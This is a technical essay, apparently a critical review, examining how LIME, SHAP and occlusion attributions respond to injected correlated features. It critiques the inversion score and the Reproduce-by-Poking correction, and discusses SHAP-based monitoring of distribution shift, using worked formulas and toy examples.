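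The correlation was also present in the linear control, but the attributions for the linear model hardly moved. This suggests that a correlation between a feature and the target is not enough to make an explainer credit the feature, and that the shift depends on the model. The more flexible model may have learned some response to the distractor. The control does not rule out a fault in the explainers that appears only with nonlinear models, for example because interactions increase sampling error.

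### Where the correlation could enter an explanation

To explain an image of a circle with a bright corner, LIME and occlusion use only that image, the network and a way of altering the image, not the other test images. The explanation would therefore be the same if every square also had a bright corner, even though the corner pixel would then not help predict the class. The same holds for SHAP when its background data comes from the training set.

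The correlation can affect such an explanation only through which inputs receive which values. In the table, a row with a high target gets a high value of xⱼ′, and the model then processes that value like any other. When conditional SHAP is fitted to the test data, the correlation can also affect the explanation through that fit. This could produce the kind of shift that Tan and colleagues describe, but it could not explain a shift under LIME or occlusion.

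The tabular injection also changes the column's spread as well as its correlation with the target. Suppose the distractor had a standard deviation of 1 in training, while the target has a standard deviation of 3. With σ = 0.5, the overwritten column has a standard deviation of 2.45. For a model with a fixed small slope on that column, the average size of the column's scores would rise by a factor of about 2.45, even if shuffling the new values among the rows had destroyed the correlation. Without a shuffled control, it is hard to tell how much of the shift comes from the correlation and how much from the larger values.

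### Why the models may have responded

Adding a feature after training can change the model's output because it changes the input, even though Tan and colleagues are right that the model's parameters stay the same.

The tabular distractors were inputs throughout training, so the model could fit chance patterns in them. Neural networks seem prone to this. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) reports that adding uninformative features widened the accuracy gap between simple neural networks and tree-based models, and that removing such features narrowed it. *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* (2023) found that a multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network, overfitted to added columns of random noise more than XGBoost, a tree-based method. A transformer designed for tables was about as robust as XGBoost,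 so not all networks share this weakness.

Irrelevant features also affect tree-based models. *When do Random Forests work?* (2025) finds that they increase the bias of a random forest, which averages many decision trees. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which noise features received importance, especially in deep trees with small leaves. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) describes a forest of 100 trees trained on records of the Titanic's passengers, including each passenger's ID number. SHAP gave the ID number non-zero scores, even though it is useless for predicting who survived.

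The Titanic example raises the same question as Tan and colleagues' experiment. The tree version of SHAP gives a score of zero to any feature on which no tree splits, so the non-zero scores for the ID number mean that the forest had split on it and that its output changed with it. Multiplying each score by the passenger's actual outcome before averaging removed the spurious contribution on passengers whom a tree had not seen in training. This suggests that the forest's response to the number was real but did not help it predict new cases. A score that reflects such a response is faithful to the forest, although the 2020 work treats the non-zero scores as a defect of SHAP.

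A low attribution before the injection would not prove that the model ignored the distractor. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared many models of similar accuracy on housing and wine data and found that 26% to 33% of the features SHAP or LIME ranked as irrelevant still influenced predictions or explanations. The injection may also push the distractor beyond its training range. A decision tree's output stays constant once a value has passed the last split, but the output of many neural networks keeps changing roughly linearly, so a slope too small to matter when the distractor is 1 may noticeably affect the output when it is 6.

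The corner pixel raises a different problem, because the training images provide no evidence about it. If the corner is black, with a value of zero, in every training image, then in a fully connected network the gradient for each first-layer weight on that pixel is always zero, because it is proportional to the pixel's value. Unless the training procedure shrinks all weights, these weights keep their random starting values, and brightening the pixel adds an arbitrary amount to the next layer. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the image, so a filter that learned to detect the edge of a circle may also react to an isolated bright dot. Bigger marks can have a large effect. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested a cat-or-dog network trained on images without watermarks. When watermarks appeared in the test images, mostly on the dogs, the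 network's AUROC, a ranking score out of 100, fell from 89.8 to 84.7.

"Peach" is the most likely of the three to change the model's output. Many text models represent words as vectors, and words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. A model that has learned to respond to "apple" and "banana" would therefore respond somewhat to "peach" as well, through ordinary generalisation. But a model with a fixed vocabulary that excluded "peach" might discard the word, and its output would not change.

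### What the occlusion result implies

Occlusion makes the case for a real response in the tabular model stronger. It scores a feature by the difference

sⱼ = f(x) − f(x with xⱼ replaced)

If the model ignores xⱼ, the two outputs are identical and sⱼ is exactly zero. The correlation cannot change this, because the calculation uses no other rows, no fitted line and no random sample. Rescaling the scores to sum to one would leave sⱼ at zero too. Yet in the experiment, occlusion also gave the injected tabular feature a higher attribution than before.

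Barring a mistake in the code, the model's output therefore depended on the feature. The replaced input is not especially unusual either, since it differs in only one of its six columns. The simplest explanation is that the model depended slightly on the distractor, and the injection gave the distractor larger values. If so, LIME and SHAP were right to raise its score. They may have raised it too much, but comparing their scores with the data's ground truth can't show that, because the ground truth assigns the distractor no importance however strongly the model responds to it.

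For example, if the faithful score were 0.4 and an explainer reported 1.0, the error would be 0.6, but measuring against a ground truth of zero would give an error of 1.0.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish two kinds of ground truth in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. One concerns how the data was generated, and the other concerns what influences the model's prediction, even if the model relies on something undesirable. Tan and colleagues use ground truth about how the data was generated to support a claim about what influences the model's prediction.

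*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) gives a medical example of how far an attribution's overlap with the expected region can diverge from the model's use of that region. It studied two networks that estimate from ultrasound videos how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Han and Kim compared the attributions with an expert's tracing of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. The overlap was 3.55 times the chance level for one network and 4.20 times for the other, a difference of 18%. They then replaced the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan. This moved the first network's prediction twice as much as replacing an equally large control region did, and the second network's six times as much. The attribution methods were not LIME or SHAP, but the same objection applies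 to those methods when they are scored this way, because overlap with an expert's tracing does not measure what the network uses.

### Checks that would settle the matter

The most informative missing number is f(x′) − f(x), the change in output caused by the injection alone, where x′ differs from x only in the injected feature. Measuring it takes one extra model run per input. For SHAP with a fixed background, the scores sum to the output minus a constant, so their total must change by the same amount as the output. If the output rises by 0.4 and the injected feature's score rises by 1.0, the other scores must have fallen by 0.6 in total, and that transfer of credit would need explaining.

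An unchanged output would not prove that the explainer had erred, though, because the injected feature may duplicate something already in the input. Suppose a text model outputs 1 if a sentence contains any fruit word and 0 otherwise. The scores below are for a sentence with "apple", before and after adding "peach".

| Sentence contains | Output | SHAP: apple | SHAP: peach | Occlusion: apple | Occlusion: peach |
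|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Apple" | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| "Apple" and "peach" | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |

Adding "peach" to a sentence that already contains "apple" does not change the output, but SHAP gives "peach" half the credit, and LIME would do much the same. The explanation's similarity to a ground truth that credits only "apple" falls from 100% to 71%. SHAP's explanation is still correct, because "peach" alone would produce an output of 1. Occlusion credits neither word, because removing one leaves the other. An experimenter should therefore also insert "peach" into sentences without a keyword, and brighten the corner of images from both classes.

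Han and Kim had the same problem with video. When they replaced the ventricle only in the two frames that the expert had traced, the first network's prediction changed no more than when they replaced a control region. Replacing the ventricle in all 32 frames showed that the network did depend on it. The other 30 frames had presumably supplied the same information, as "apple" does in the sentence above.

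To test whether the correlation itself affects the scores, the experimenter could inject the same feature without the correlation. This would mean shuffling the new column among the rows, brightening the corner in a random half of all images, or inserting "peach" equally often into positive and negative sentences. If the feature still gets similar scores on the same kind of input, the scores are due to its presence or size. Han and Kim's replacement of an equally large region elsewhere in the scan serves the same purpose.

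Testing the explainers directly requires a model that is certain to ignore the injected feature. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) built such a model for images in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*. They arranged four photographs in a grid, processed each one separately, and gave each its own final classifier. No photograph could affect another's result, so any credit outside the relevant photograph was an error. When applied to the input image, occlusion and gradient-based methods such as Integrated Gradients gave the disconnected photographs almost no credit. RISE, which averages the model's outputs over random masks, often did give them credit, because irrelevant pixels share masks with relevant ones. So explainers can make the kind of error Tan and colleagues suspect. Rao and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP. LIME also uses random masks, but it fits all the patches together,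 which largely separates their effects.

Tan and colleagues' models would need only a small modification for this test. Define a new model

h(x) = f(x with xⱼ set to a constant)

and explain h instead of f. For the images, this means painting the corner black before the network receives the image; for the text, it means deleting "peach" first. The new model ignores the injected feature by construction and otherwise behaves like the original. If LIME or SHAP still gave the feature a clearly non-zero score after allowing for sampling error, the explainer would be at fault. If the score vanished, the shift in the original experiment must have come from the model's response, though possibly from its response to the unrealistic inputs that the explainer created.

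One could also compute a ground truth from the model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define a part's correct score as the change in output when they remove it, f(x) − f(x without the part). The injected feature's correct score would then depend on how much the model responds to it. However, occlusion uses the same formula, so it would score perfectly by definition if it used the same replacement value. SHAP would score worse in cases such as the two fruit words, where removing one word at a time shows no effect. This ground truth is better suited to checking whether the output depends on a feature than to ranking the explainers.

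The framework they extend also avoids unfamiliar inputs by training a network on drawings of birds, some with a beak, a wing or another part missing. Removing a part later therefore does not create an image unlike any in the training set. The same precaution for the test-time injection would be to add bright corners and the word "peach" to random training examples in both classes.

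## The inversion score and the correction built on it

Tan and colleagues designed their experiments to measure *explanatory inversion*. An ordinary explanation traces how the inputs led to the output, for example that the shadow on the lung raised the predicted probability of pneumonia. An inverted explanation works backward from the output to features that would justify it. If a classifier had used only the shadow, an inverted explanation might still attribute the prediction to the hospital's tag, because tags and pneumonia occur together.

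Inversion is hard to measure because any explanation of an output must depend on that output. LIME and SHAP scores are based almost entirely on comparisons between outputs. This dependence is harmless as long as the scores depend on the output only through the inputs' effects on it. A useful measure of inversion must therefore distinguish scores that follow the model's response to a feature from scores that merely fit the final prediction.

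### How the score works

The *inversion score*, IS, combines two quantities. The first, *reliance on outputs* or R, concerns how closely the attributions follow changes in the model's output. The second, F, is a particular measure of faithfulness, based on how the attributions relate to the model's response when the features change. The formula is

IS = √( [R² + (1 − F)²] / 2 )

The score is 0 when R is 0 and F is 1, the intended ideal, and 1 when R is 1 and F is 0.

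For a random forest explained with SHAP, Tan and colleagues report R = 8.7% and F = 67.3%. Putting these into the formula gives

IS = √( [0.087² + 0.327²] / 2 ) = √( [0.0076 + 0.1069] / 2 ) = 0.239

which agrees with the reported 24%. Almost all of it comes from F. If R had been zero, IS would still have been 23.1%.

Because squaring treats the two parts alike, very different explanations can get the same score. With R = 32.7% and F = 91.3%, IS would also be 23.9%, but the main problem would instead be reliance on outputs. A rise in IS therefore can't show which part changed. For the random forest, IS would rise by 16 points if F fell from 67% to 44%, or if R rose from 9% to 46%.

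### How the score changed after the injection

Injecting the correlated feature raised IS for both methods on all three types of data, though by very different amounts.

| Data | Rise in IS with SHAP | Rise in IS with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 14 to 18 points | 14 to 18 points |
| Images | 16.5 points | 8.3 points |
| Text | 10 points | 0.4 points |

The rise in IS on tabular data looks much larger than the fall in cosine similarity to the ground truth, which was at most 5.4 points. The formula lets IS rise by at most 0.71 points for each point that F falls, so if R stayed the same, a rise of 14 points means F fell by at least 20. Either the attributions became much worse at describing the model, or F responded to something else that the injection changed.

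The text results are the most informative about the explainers. Inserting "peach" changes a given model's output by the same amount whether we then run SHAP or LIME, so the gap between 10 points and 0.4 must come from the explainers or from how the score treats them. This is some evidence that the model's response doesn't explain everything, but we can't tell from it which method was right. SHAP may have given "peach" too much credit, or LIME may have missed a real response to it. LIME's score may also have been so poor beforehand that it had little room to get worse.

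The inversion score rose further when Tan and colleagues injected more features or made the correlation stronger. They took this as evidence that spurious correlations cause inversion, but a model that depends slightly on the distractors could produce the same pattern, since each extra injected feature can shift its output further.

Strengthening the correlation can cause a similar problem, depending on how the experimenter does it. Suppose the target has a standard deviation of 3 and the noise has one of 0.5. Doubling the slope from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the correlation only from 0.92 to 0.98, but it nearly doubles the spread of the injected column, from 1.30 to 2.45. A model that responds to the column at all will then respond about twice as much. Keeping the slope at 0.8 and cutting the noise from 1 to 0.5 raises the correlation by the same amount, but the spread falls slightly, from 2.60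 to 2.45. If IS rose just as much in the second case, the correlation would be a better explanation than the size of the values.

### The score depends on the units of the output

A measure of faithfulness should give full marks to an explanation that is exactly right. As printed, F does not always do so. Consider the model f = 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂, and change each feature by one unit. Each change moves the output by 0.5, so the exact attributions are 0.5 and 0.5. The printed formula gives these attributions F = 0.5. Even with R at its ideal value of zero, IS is then

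√( [0 + 0.5²] / 2 ) = 0.35

For f = x₁ + x₂, the exact attributions are 1 and 1, and the formula gives F = 1 and IS = 0.

The two models could be the same model in different units. If x₁ + x₂ predicts a weight in kilograms, 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ predicts the same weight in units of two kilograms. Changing the units raises the inversion score from 0% to 35%, about twice the largest rise in the table above, without changing the model's reasoning or the quality of the explanation.

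How much this matters depends on what we compare. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) treats two criteria as equivalent if they rank all explanations of the same output in the same order. By that standard, a rescaling that depends on the model and the input does no harm, because it applies equally to every explanation being ranked. But the rise in IS is measured between an input with the injected feature and one without it. If the injection changes how strongly the output responds, F can change even though the explainer is as accurate as before.

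The same weakness may affect the linear control. With tiny coefficients on the distractors, the linear model's outputs would hardly change, and neither would a scale-dependent score. The neural networks may have responded more, in which case the contrast between the linear model and the others would reflect the size of the models' responses, and the explainers could be equally faithful to both.

However, the code behind the experiments may normalise the attributions or the outputs before computing F, for instance by making them sum to one. The two models above would then get the same score, and this criticism would not apply to the published numbers. The printed formula would still be wrong for anyone repeating the calculation.

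### Whether high reliance on outputs is good or bad

A more basic problem is that a high R counts against an explanation in the formula for IS, but elsewhere Tan and colleagues treat a high R as a good sign. Both can't be right, and there is a reasonable argument for treating a high R as a good sign.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness as a correlation between attributions and changes in the model's output. They set a group of features to a baseline value and record how much the output changes. They repeat this for many groups of the same size, then calculate the correlation between the changes and the groups' summed attributions. A high correlation indicates a more faithful explanation, because removing features with large attributions should change the output more.

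If R were this correlation, the formula for IS would give bad scores to accurate explanations. An explanation with perfect F and a correlation of 1 would get √(1/2) ≈ 0.71, far worse than the random forest's 24%. A charitable reading is that R is something like one minus a correlation, so that a low value is good. This would make the formula for IS reasonable and explain the 8.7% for SHAP, whose scores usually track changes in the output quite well. But "reliance on outputs" would then be a misleading name, because a low R would mean that the attributions closely followed changes in the output.

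Replacing IS with an established criterion would not remove the need to make choices. Shanklin and colleagues also examine *infidelity*, a criterion from earlier work that measures the average squared error of the explanation's predictions:

infidelity = average of ( φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

Here φ is the list of attributions, I is a change to the input, and φ·I is the change in output that the attributions predict. Lower infidelity is better. For both of the two-feature models above, the exact attributions have an infidelity of zero, whatever units the output is in.

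This criterion and the correlation can give different results. For example, suppose the model is f = 3x₁ + x₂, which does not depend on x₃, and the input is (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero. Setting x₁, x₂ and x₃ to zero one at a time lowers the output by 3, 1 and 0, respectively.

| Attributions (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Correlation with output changes | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (3, 1, 1) | 0.94 | 0.33 |
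| (8, 6, 5) | 1 | 25 |

The last explanation gives the ignored feature a score of 5, but its correlation is perfect because it adds the same amount to every feature's score. It therefore ranks higher on correlation than (3, 1, 1), which has one small error, but lower on infidelity. Infidelity is clearly the better choice here for checking whether an explainer credits a tag that the classifier ignores, since any credit for the tag counts directly as an error.

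Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can also occur between infidelity and each of two tests used for text, and between the two tests themselves. *Sufficiency* is the fall in the predicted class's probability when only the selected words remain, and *comprehensiveness* is the fall when those words are deleted. A good selection has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Suppose the predicted class has a probability of 1 for the full sentence. Keeping only word A gives 0.8 and keeping only word B gives 0.5, while deleting A gives 0.9 and deleting B gives 0.4. A then scores better on sufficiency (0.2 against 0.5), and B scores better on comprehensiveness (0.6 against 0.1). This could happen if A is one of several words that carry the same evidence and B is a word that the others need to have their effect.

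Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements are not always measurement errors. Faithfulness does not specify which input changes to compare, what counts as a favourable response, or how to combine the results, so anyone using a criterion has to justify these choices for their purpose. This seems to me a good defence of having several criteria, but it does little to defend IS, because its problems with units and the direction of R remain whatever the purpose.

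### Reproduce-by-Poking

Tan and colleagues also propose a correction, *Reproduce-by-Poking* (RBP), which works with any explainer that produces attributions. It changes, or "pokes", the input, checks how far each attribution deviates as a result, and shrinks those that are unstable. In symbols,

new φⱼ = φⱼ / (1 + λ·δⱼ)

where φⱼ is the original attribution, δⱼ is its deviation and λ sets the strength of the correction. The thought behind it is that a score that reflects a real relationship between input and output should survive a small test, while a score that merely rationalises the output may not.

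The abstract gives the average benefit as a 1.8% reduction in inversion, meaning that IS rose on injection by 1.8 percentage points less with RBP than without it. The typical rise on tabular data was 16 points, so a reduction of that size would leave about nine-tenths of it. In 4 of the 15 comparisons, 3 of them involving LIME, IS rose more with RBP than without it. Even if RBP helped in the other 11, that result could be due to chance, since a fair coin lands heads at least 11 times in 15 tosses about 6% of the time. The comparisons also share data and models, so they carry less information than 15 separate tosses.

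A corrected explainer can show a smaller rise in IS after the injection and still have a higher IS than the original. Suppose the original's IS goes from 24% to 40%, and the corrected version's goes from 30% to 44%. The rise falls from 16 points to 14, but the corrected explanation is worse both before and after the injection. A corrected explainer can also have a larger rise but lower scores, so a larger rise in four comparisons does not by itself prove that RBP made the explanations worse.

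Sampling error is one possible reason for LIME's poor results. Unless RBP fixes the random seed or averages over many runs, part of the deviation it measures will be noise, and it would then shrink scores more or less at random. Using more samples would reduce the noise directly.

### What the theorems guarantee

Tan and colleagues state that RBP is guaranteed to mitigate inversion as they measure it, and they support this partly with a convergence theorem. The theorem concerns a limit, so it doesn't establish the size of the effect in practice, which is small here. With the published setting of λ = 0.1, the formula gives the following.

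| Deviation δ | Attribution that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 90 | 10% |

A deviation of 1 thus shrinks an attribution by only 9%. If an injected feature scores 1 with a deviation of 1, and the only other feature scores 2 and is perfectly stable, the injected feature's share of the total falls from 33% to 31%, which a reader of the explanation would not notice. The attribution approaches zero only as λ·δ grows without limit, which cannot happen at a fixed λ if the deviations are bounded.

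Raising λ would strengthen the correction but also affect useful features. When λ is very large, any feature whose score changes at all loses nearly all its credit. Each score is then roughly proportional to φⱼ/δⱼ, so the explanation ranks features by how stable their scores are relative to their size.

The proof also treats R in a way that does not match the definition of R. This matters because shrinking attributions need not change a correlation. If every deviation is 1, RBP divides every score by 1.1, which leaves the ranking of the features and the correlation between the scores and the output's changes unchanged. A proof that shrinkage reduces R would have to use a version of R that depends on the size of the scores, or assume that the deviations differ between features in a way that lowers R.

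### Why instability is a doubtful sign of error

RBP penalizes unstable attributions, but instability is often not a fault, because a faithful attribution should change when the feature's contribution changes. Suppose f = 10x₁ + x₂, the input is (1, 1), and the background averages are zero. The SHAP scores are 10 and 1, and both are correct. If we move each feature by one unit, their scores deviate by 10 and 1. At λ = 0.1, the correction turns the scores into 5 and 0.91, so the first feature appears to be 5.5 times as important as the second instead of ten times. The corrected scores also no longer sum to the output of 11, so the explanation loses one of SHAP's main guarantees.

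Bhatt and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their measure of stability, which they call *sensitivity* and keep separate from faithfulness. They compare an input's explanation only with those of nearby inputs that have the same model output. In the linear example, moving x₁ by one unit changes the output by 10, so their measure would exclude that comparison. This restriction is not quite sufficient, because two features can change in ways that cancel and leave the output the same, but it rules out the most obvious cases in which the explanation should change.

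An explainer that returned the same scores for every input would also have zero sensitivity, but it would be uninformative. Bhatt and colleagues therefore want explanations to be faithful as well as stable. They also prove that a weighted average of two explanations is, on average, no more sensitive than the weighted average of their sensitivities. Averaging seems to me safer than RBP's shrinkage for reducing noise, at least when the noise is random, because it doesn't push every unstable score towards zero. It would not help if the explainers all made the same mistake.

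RBP can also make it harder for an auditor to find a spurious correlation. Suppose the classifier uses the hospital's tag, but only when the shadow on the lung is faint. The tag's score would then vary a good deal between similar X-rays, and RBP would shrink it, particularly at a high λ.

### Later work

ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, lists the study as a poster at a 2025 workshop on interpretability. The workshop abstract still gives the average improvement as 1.8%. Nobody seems to have independently replicated the inversion score or RBP, or published a reply to either, so the objections above are based on the formulas and the reported results.

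*Probing to Refine* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later gave "explanatory inversion" a different meaning, a technique for training small language models on the answers of larger ones. The larger model answers extra questions about a problem, such as why subtraction is the right operation or what would follow if a premise were different, and the small model learns from these answers. Five of the six authors also worked on the 2025 study, but here inversion is desirable. The experiments measure how well the small models reason and provide no new evidence about LIME or SHAP.

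## Tabular models when the dependence between features changes

Tan and colleagues changed how a feature related to the target. The relation between two features can also change, even if each feature's own distribution stays the same. Suppose a hospital used to tag X-rays at random and now tags mostly those with a shadow on the lung. The share of tagged images and the share with shadows may stay the same, but tags and shadows now occur together more often. This can change the SHAP values in several of the ways described earlier.

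### Correlated background data

Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, generated two data sets with two features each, both spread evenly between −1 and 1. The features were independent in one data set and had a correlation of 0.5 in the other. The same formula determined the classes in both:

y = cos(πx₁²/180) − sin(πx₂/180) + x₁x₂

For values this small, the cosine is almost exactly 1 and the sine is below 0.02, so the class depends almost entirely on the product x₁x₂.

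Barr and colleagues trained one small neural network on correlated data and another on uncorrelated data, then explained each with SHAP, using its own training data as the background. The SHAP values were lower for the network trained on correlated data. When they explained that network again using the uncorrelated data as the background, its SHAP values looked essentially the same as the other network's.

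A simplified model shows why. Let f = x₁x₂, with both features averaging zero, and let k be the average of x₁x₂ over the background. Marginal SHAP starts from an average output of k. If only one feature is known, the average output is zero, because the other feature averages zero. The attributions are therefore

φ₁ = φ₂ = (x₁x₂ − k) / 2

With independent features, k is zero and each feature scores 0.5 at the input (1, 1). A correlation of 0.5 makes k about 0.16 here, which lowers each score to 0.42. At (1, −1), the same correlation lowers each score from −0.5 to −0.58. Every score drops by the same amount, so positive scores move closer to zero and negative ones move further away.

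The last step of the experiment changed only the background, so the background must have caused the drop in SHAP values. If the network trained on correlated data had learned a different function, its scores would have remained different after the swap. Barr and colleagues conclude that the drop was an artefact of the average output, not a bias that the network had learned. They compared contour plots rather than numbers, so they could have missed small differences between the networks. The correlation was also moderate, and about a third of the rows still had features of opposite sign, so the network trained on many such inputs. With a near-perfect correlation, it would have had few or none, and the two networks might have differed on those inputs.

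Another of their experiments probably did change the model. They added two redundant columns, each a random linear combination of the original features, and two columns of noise, then retrained the network. The SHAP values changed considerably, and adding them up across all the columns did not recover the original values. The new network could get the same information from several columns, so its SHAP values may faithfully describe a different way of computing the same prediction.

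### Explanation shift

In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) propose monitoring a deployed model by comparing its SHAP values on new data with those on data like its training set. They call a difference between the two distributions of SHAP values an *explanation shift*. They aim to detect changes that affect the model without waiting for the correct labels.

In their simplest example, Mougan and colleagues derive that SHAP values change for a linear model, f = ax₁ + bx₂, whose features are independent in training but have a correlation of ρ in the new data. Each feature's own distribution stays the same.

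This holds only for the conditional value function. Suppose each feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The marginal score of x₁ is ax₁, so its distribution cannot change if the distribution of x₁ does not. The conditional score, fitted to the new data, is

φ₁ = ax₁ + (ρ/2)(bx₁ − ax₂)

For example, with a = b = 1 and the input (2, 0), the marginal attributions are (2, 0) whatever the correlation. The conditional attributions are (2, 0) when ρ is 0 and (2.5, −0.5) when ρ is 0.5. As with the ignored feature earlier, the difference comes entirely from the data the explainer uses.

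An analyst who monitored each marginal score separately would miss the change in this example. Monitoring the predictions would reveal it, because the variance of x₁ + x₂ rises from 2 to 3 when the correlation rises to 0.5.

Mougan and colleagues also trained a nonlinear model, boosted decision trees, to predict x₁x₂ plus noise from two independent features, then raised the correlation between the features to 0.2. With 50,000 rows from each data set, a standard test found no difference in the distribution of either feature (p = 0.33 and 0.60). The same test on the SHAP values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

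Marginal SHAP would also have changed here. With an uncorrelated background, each feature's score is x₁x₂/2, half the prediction. The product is positive in 50% of the original rows and 56% of the new ones, a difference that a test on 50,000 rows would easily detect. But because each score is half the prediction, testing the predictions would work equally well. The experiment shows that SHAP values can reveal a change that separate tests of the features miss, but not that they reveal more than the predictions do.

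For tree models, Mougan and colleagues used the original version of TreeSHAP, which relies only on the training rows, so a row's scores don't depend on the other rows that arrive with it. The SHAP values in the experiment therefore changed because the model received different combinations of inputs, not because the explainer adapted to the new correlation. For linear models, they used an implementation that accounts for correlations between features. Fitting that implementation to new data can change the scores even for the same row and the same model.

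### How well SHAP values detect changed data

A later thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025), compares explanation shift with other ways of detecting a change. Its detector is a classifier trained to distinguish SHAP values on new data from SHAP values on held-out data resembling the training set. If the classifier does no better than chance, the monitor reports no shift.

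One test used the target x₁x₂ + x₃ and gradually increased the correlation ρ between x₁ and x₂. The table shows how closely each monitor's output followed ρ.

| What the monitor compares | Method | Correlation of its output with ρ |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | Classifier | 0.99 |
| Predictions | Wasserstein distance | 0.97 |
| Predictions | Classifier | 0.96 |
| Predictions | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.70 |
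| Inputs | Classifier | 0.18 |
| Inputs | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.01 |

SHAP values did best, but only slightly better than two of the methods based on predictions. They have an advantage in this test because they separate the changing part of the prediction, x₁x₂, from x₃, which acts as noise. These figures measure how steadily a monitor's output rises with ρ, not how small a change it can detect or how often it raises a false alarm.

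The choice of classifier may also partly explain the poor result for the inputs. The classifier for SHAP values was a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the columns. If the classifier for the inputs was also a logistic regression, it could hardly have detected a change in correlation alone, because neither feature's average had changed. The SHAP values already included the product x₁x₂. A classifier that could multiply features might have done well on the raw inputs.

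The advantage disappeared on real census data. Mougan Navarro trained boosted trees to predict income, then gradually increased the share of the new data that came from an ethnic group missing from the training data. The SHAP monitor's output had a correlation of 0.98 with that share, the same as the Wasserstein distance between predictions and slightly below the 0.99 for a simple test of the inputs. SHAP values may be mainly useful for identifying which features are involved. When he applied a model trained on Californian data from 2014 to people in Puerto Rico in 2018, the detector pointed to place of birth.

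Other results suggest that these monitors do respond to the model. When the new group appeared, deeper decision trees showed an explanation shift, but trees only one or two levels deep did not. Separately, Mougan and colleagues trained boosted trees on three features, one of which was unrelated to the target, and then raised that feature by one standard deviation. Neither the predictions nor the SHAP values changed detectably, as we would expect from a model that makes almost no use of that feature. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, did find a shift after they overwrote a distractor.

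In Mougan Navarro's comparison, LIME worked about as well as SHAP for detecting changes but took much longer to run. He also warns that LIME's explanations may be unstable because they depend on how the user defines the neighbourhood.

### When a correlation reverses

None of these monitors can detect a change in the relation between the features and the target if the features look the same. Detecting such a change requires labels, as Mougan Navarro notes. This limits what SHAP can show about a shortcut that reverses, for example if one hospital tags its pneumonia patients and another tags its healthy ones.

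Let s = 1 if an X-ray shows a shadow and −1 otherwise, let t = 1 if it has a tag and −1 otherwise, and let the model be f = s + t. Suppose both values of each feature are equally common. The attributions below are for an X-ray with a shadow but no tag, where f = 0.

| Relation between shadow and tag | Correlation | Marginal attributions (shadow, tag) | Conditional attributions (shadow, tag) |
|---|---|---|---|
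| Usually together | 0.8 | (1, −1) | (1.8, −1.8) |
| Usually apart | −0.8 | (1, −1) | (0.2, −0.2) |

The marginal attributions are faithful, because the model treats this image the same way at both hospitals. But the tag has the same average importance at both, although it improves predictions at one and worsens them at the other. An analyst with labels could apply the correction from the Titanic example, multiplying each tag score by the true outcome (1 for pneumonia, −1 for no pneumonia) before averaging. The average would then change sign when the correlation reversed.

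Some methods score the statistical relation between a feature and the output instead of running the model on altered inputs. In *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio*, Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues (2026) propose one such method, ExCIR, partly because they think LIME and SHAP tend to misrank correlated features. ExCIR gives each feature one score between 0 and 1 for the whole data set. A reversal is a natural test for ExCIR because it completely changes the relation between the feature and the label.

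The definition of the score, however, simplifies to

(D²/2) / (Vₓ + V_y + D²/2)

where D is the difference between the average of the feature and the average of the output, and Vₓ and V_y are their variances. Nothing in this formula depends on whether the feature and the output rise and fall together. Shuffling the feature's column would leave its score unchanged, as would reversing a tag that half the images carry, if the average and variance of the output stayed the same.

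A feature identical to the output would score zero, because D would be zero. An unrelated feature with a mean of 10 would score 0.96 if the output had a mean of 0 and both variances were 1. Centering every column at zero would not help, because every feature would then score zero. The code may compute something else, but the printed definition cannot detect a reversed correlation or correct a SHAP ranking.

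An earlier study of the method, *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025), found that ExCIR's rankings agreed strongly with SHAP's (Kendall rank correlation 0.82) and moderately with LIME's (0.51). The rank correlation with true feature importance was only 0.29, and confounding distorted the rankings. The study advises treating such scores as indicators of global dependence, not as causal attributions. Even a score that did measure dependence would therefore not show whether a model had responded to a reversed feature.

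### Suppressors

The suppressors mentioned earlier help a model only by removing noise from another feature. Let z be the target, equal to 1 for patients with a disease and −1 for others. A blood test measures z plus the patient's natural baseline d, and a separate test measures the baseline alone:

- x₁ = z + d
- x₂ = d

If the baseline is unrelated to the disease, x₂ alone does not help predict z. But the best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which recovers z exactly. Raising x₂ by one lowers the model's output by one, so a faithful explanation must attribute part of the output to x₂.

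For a patient with z = 1 and d = −0.5, the input is (0.5, −0.5). With background averages of zero, marginal SHAP gives 0.5 to each feature. If half the patients have the disease and d follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, conditional SHAP gives 0.73 to x₁ and 0.27 to x₂. Knowing x₂ alone does not change the expected output, but x₂ still gets credit because, once x₁ is known, it shows how much of x₁ is baseline.

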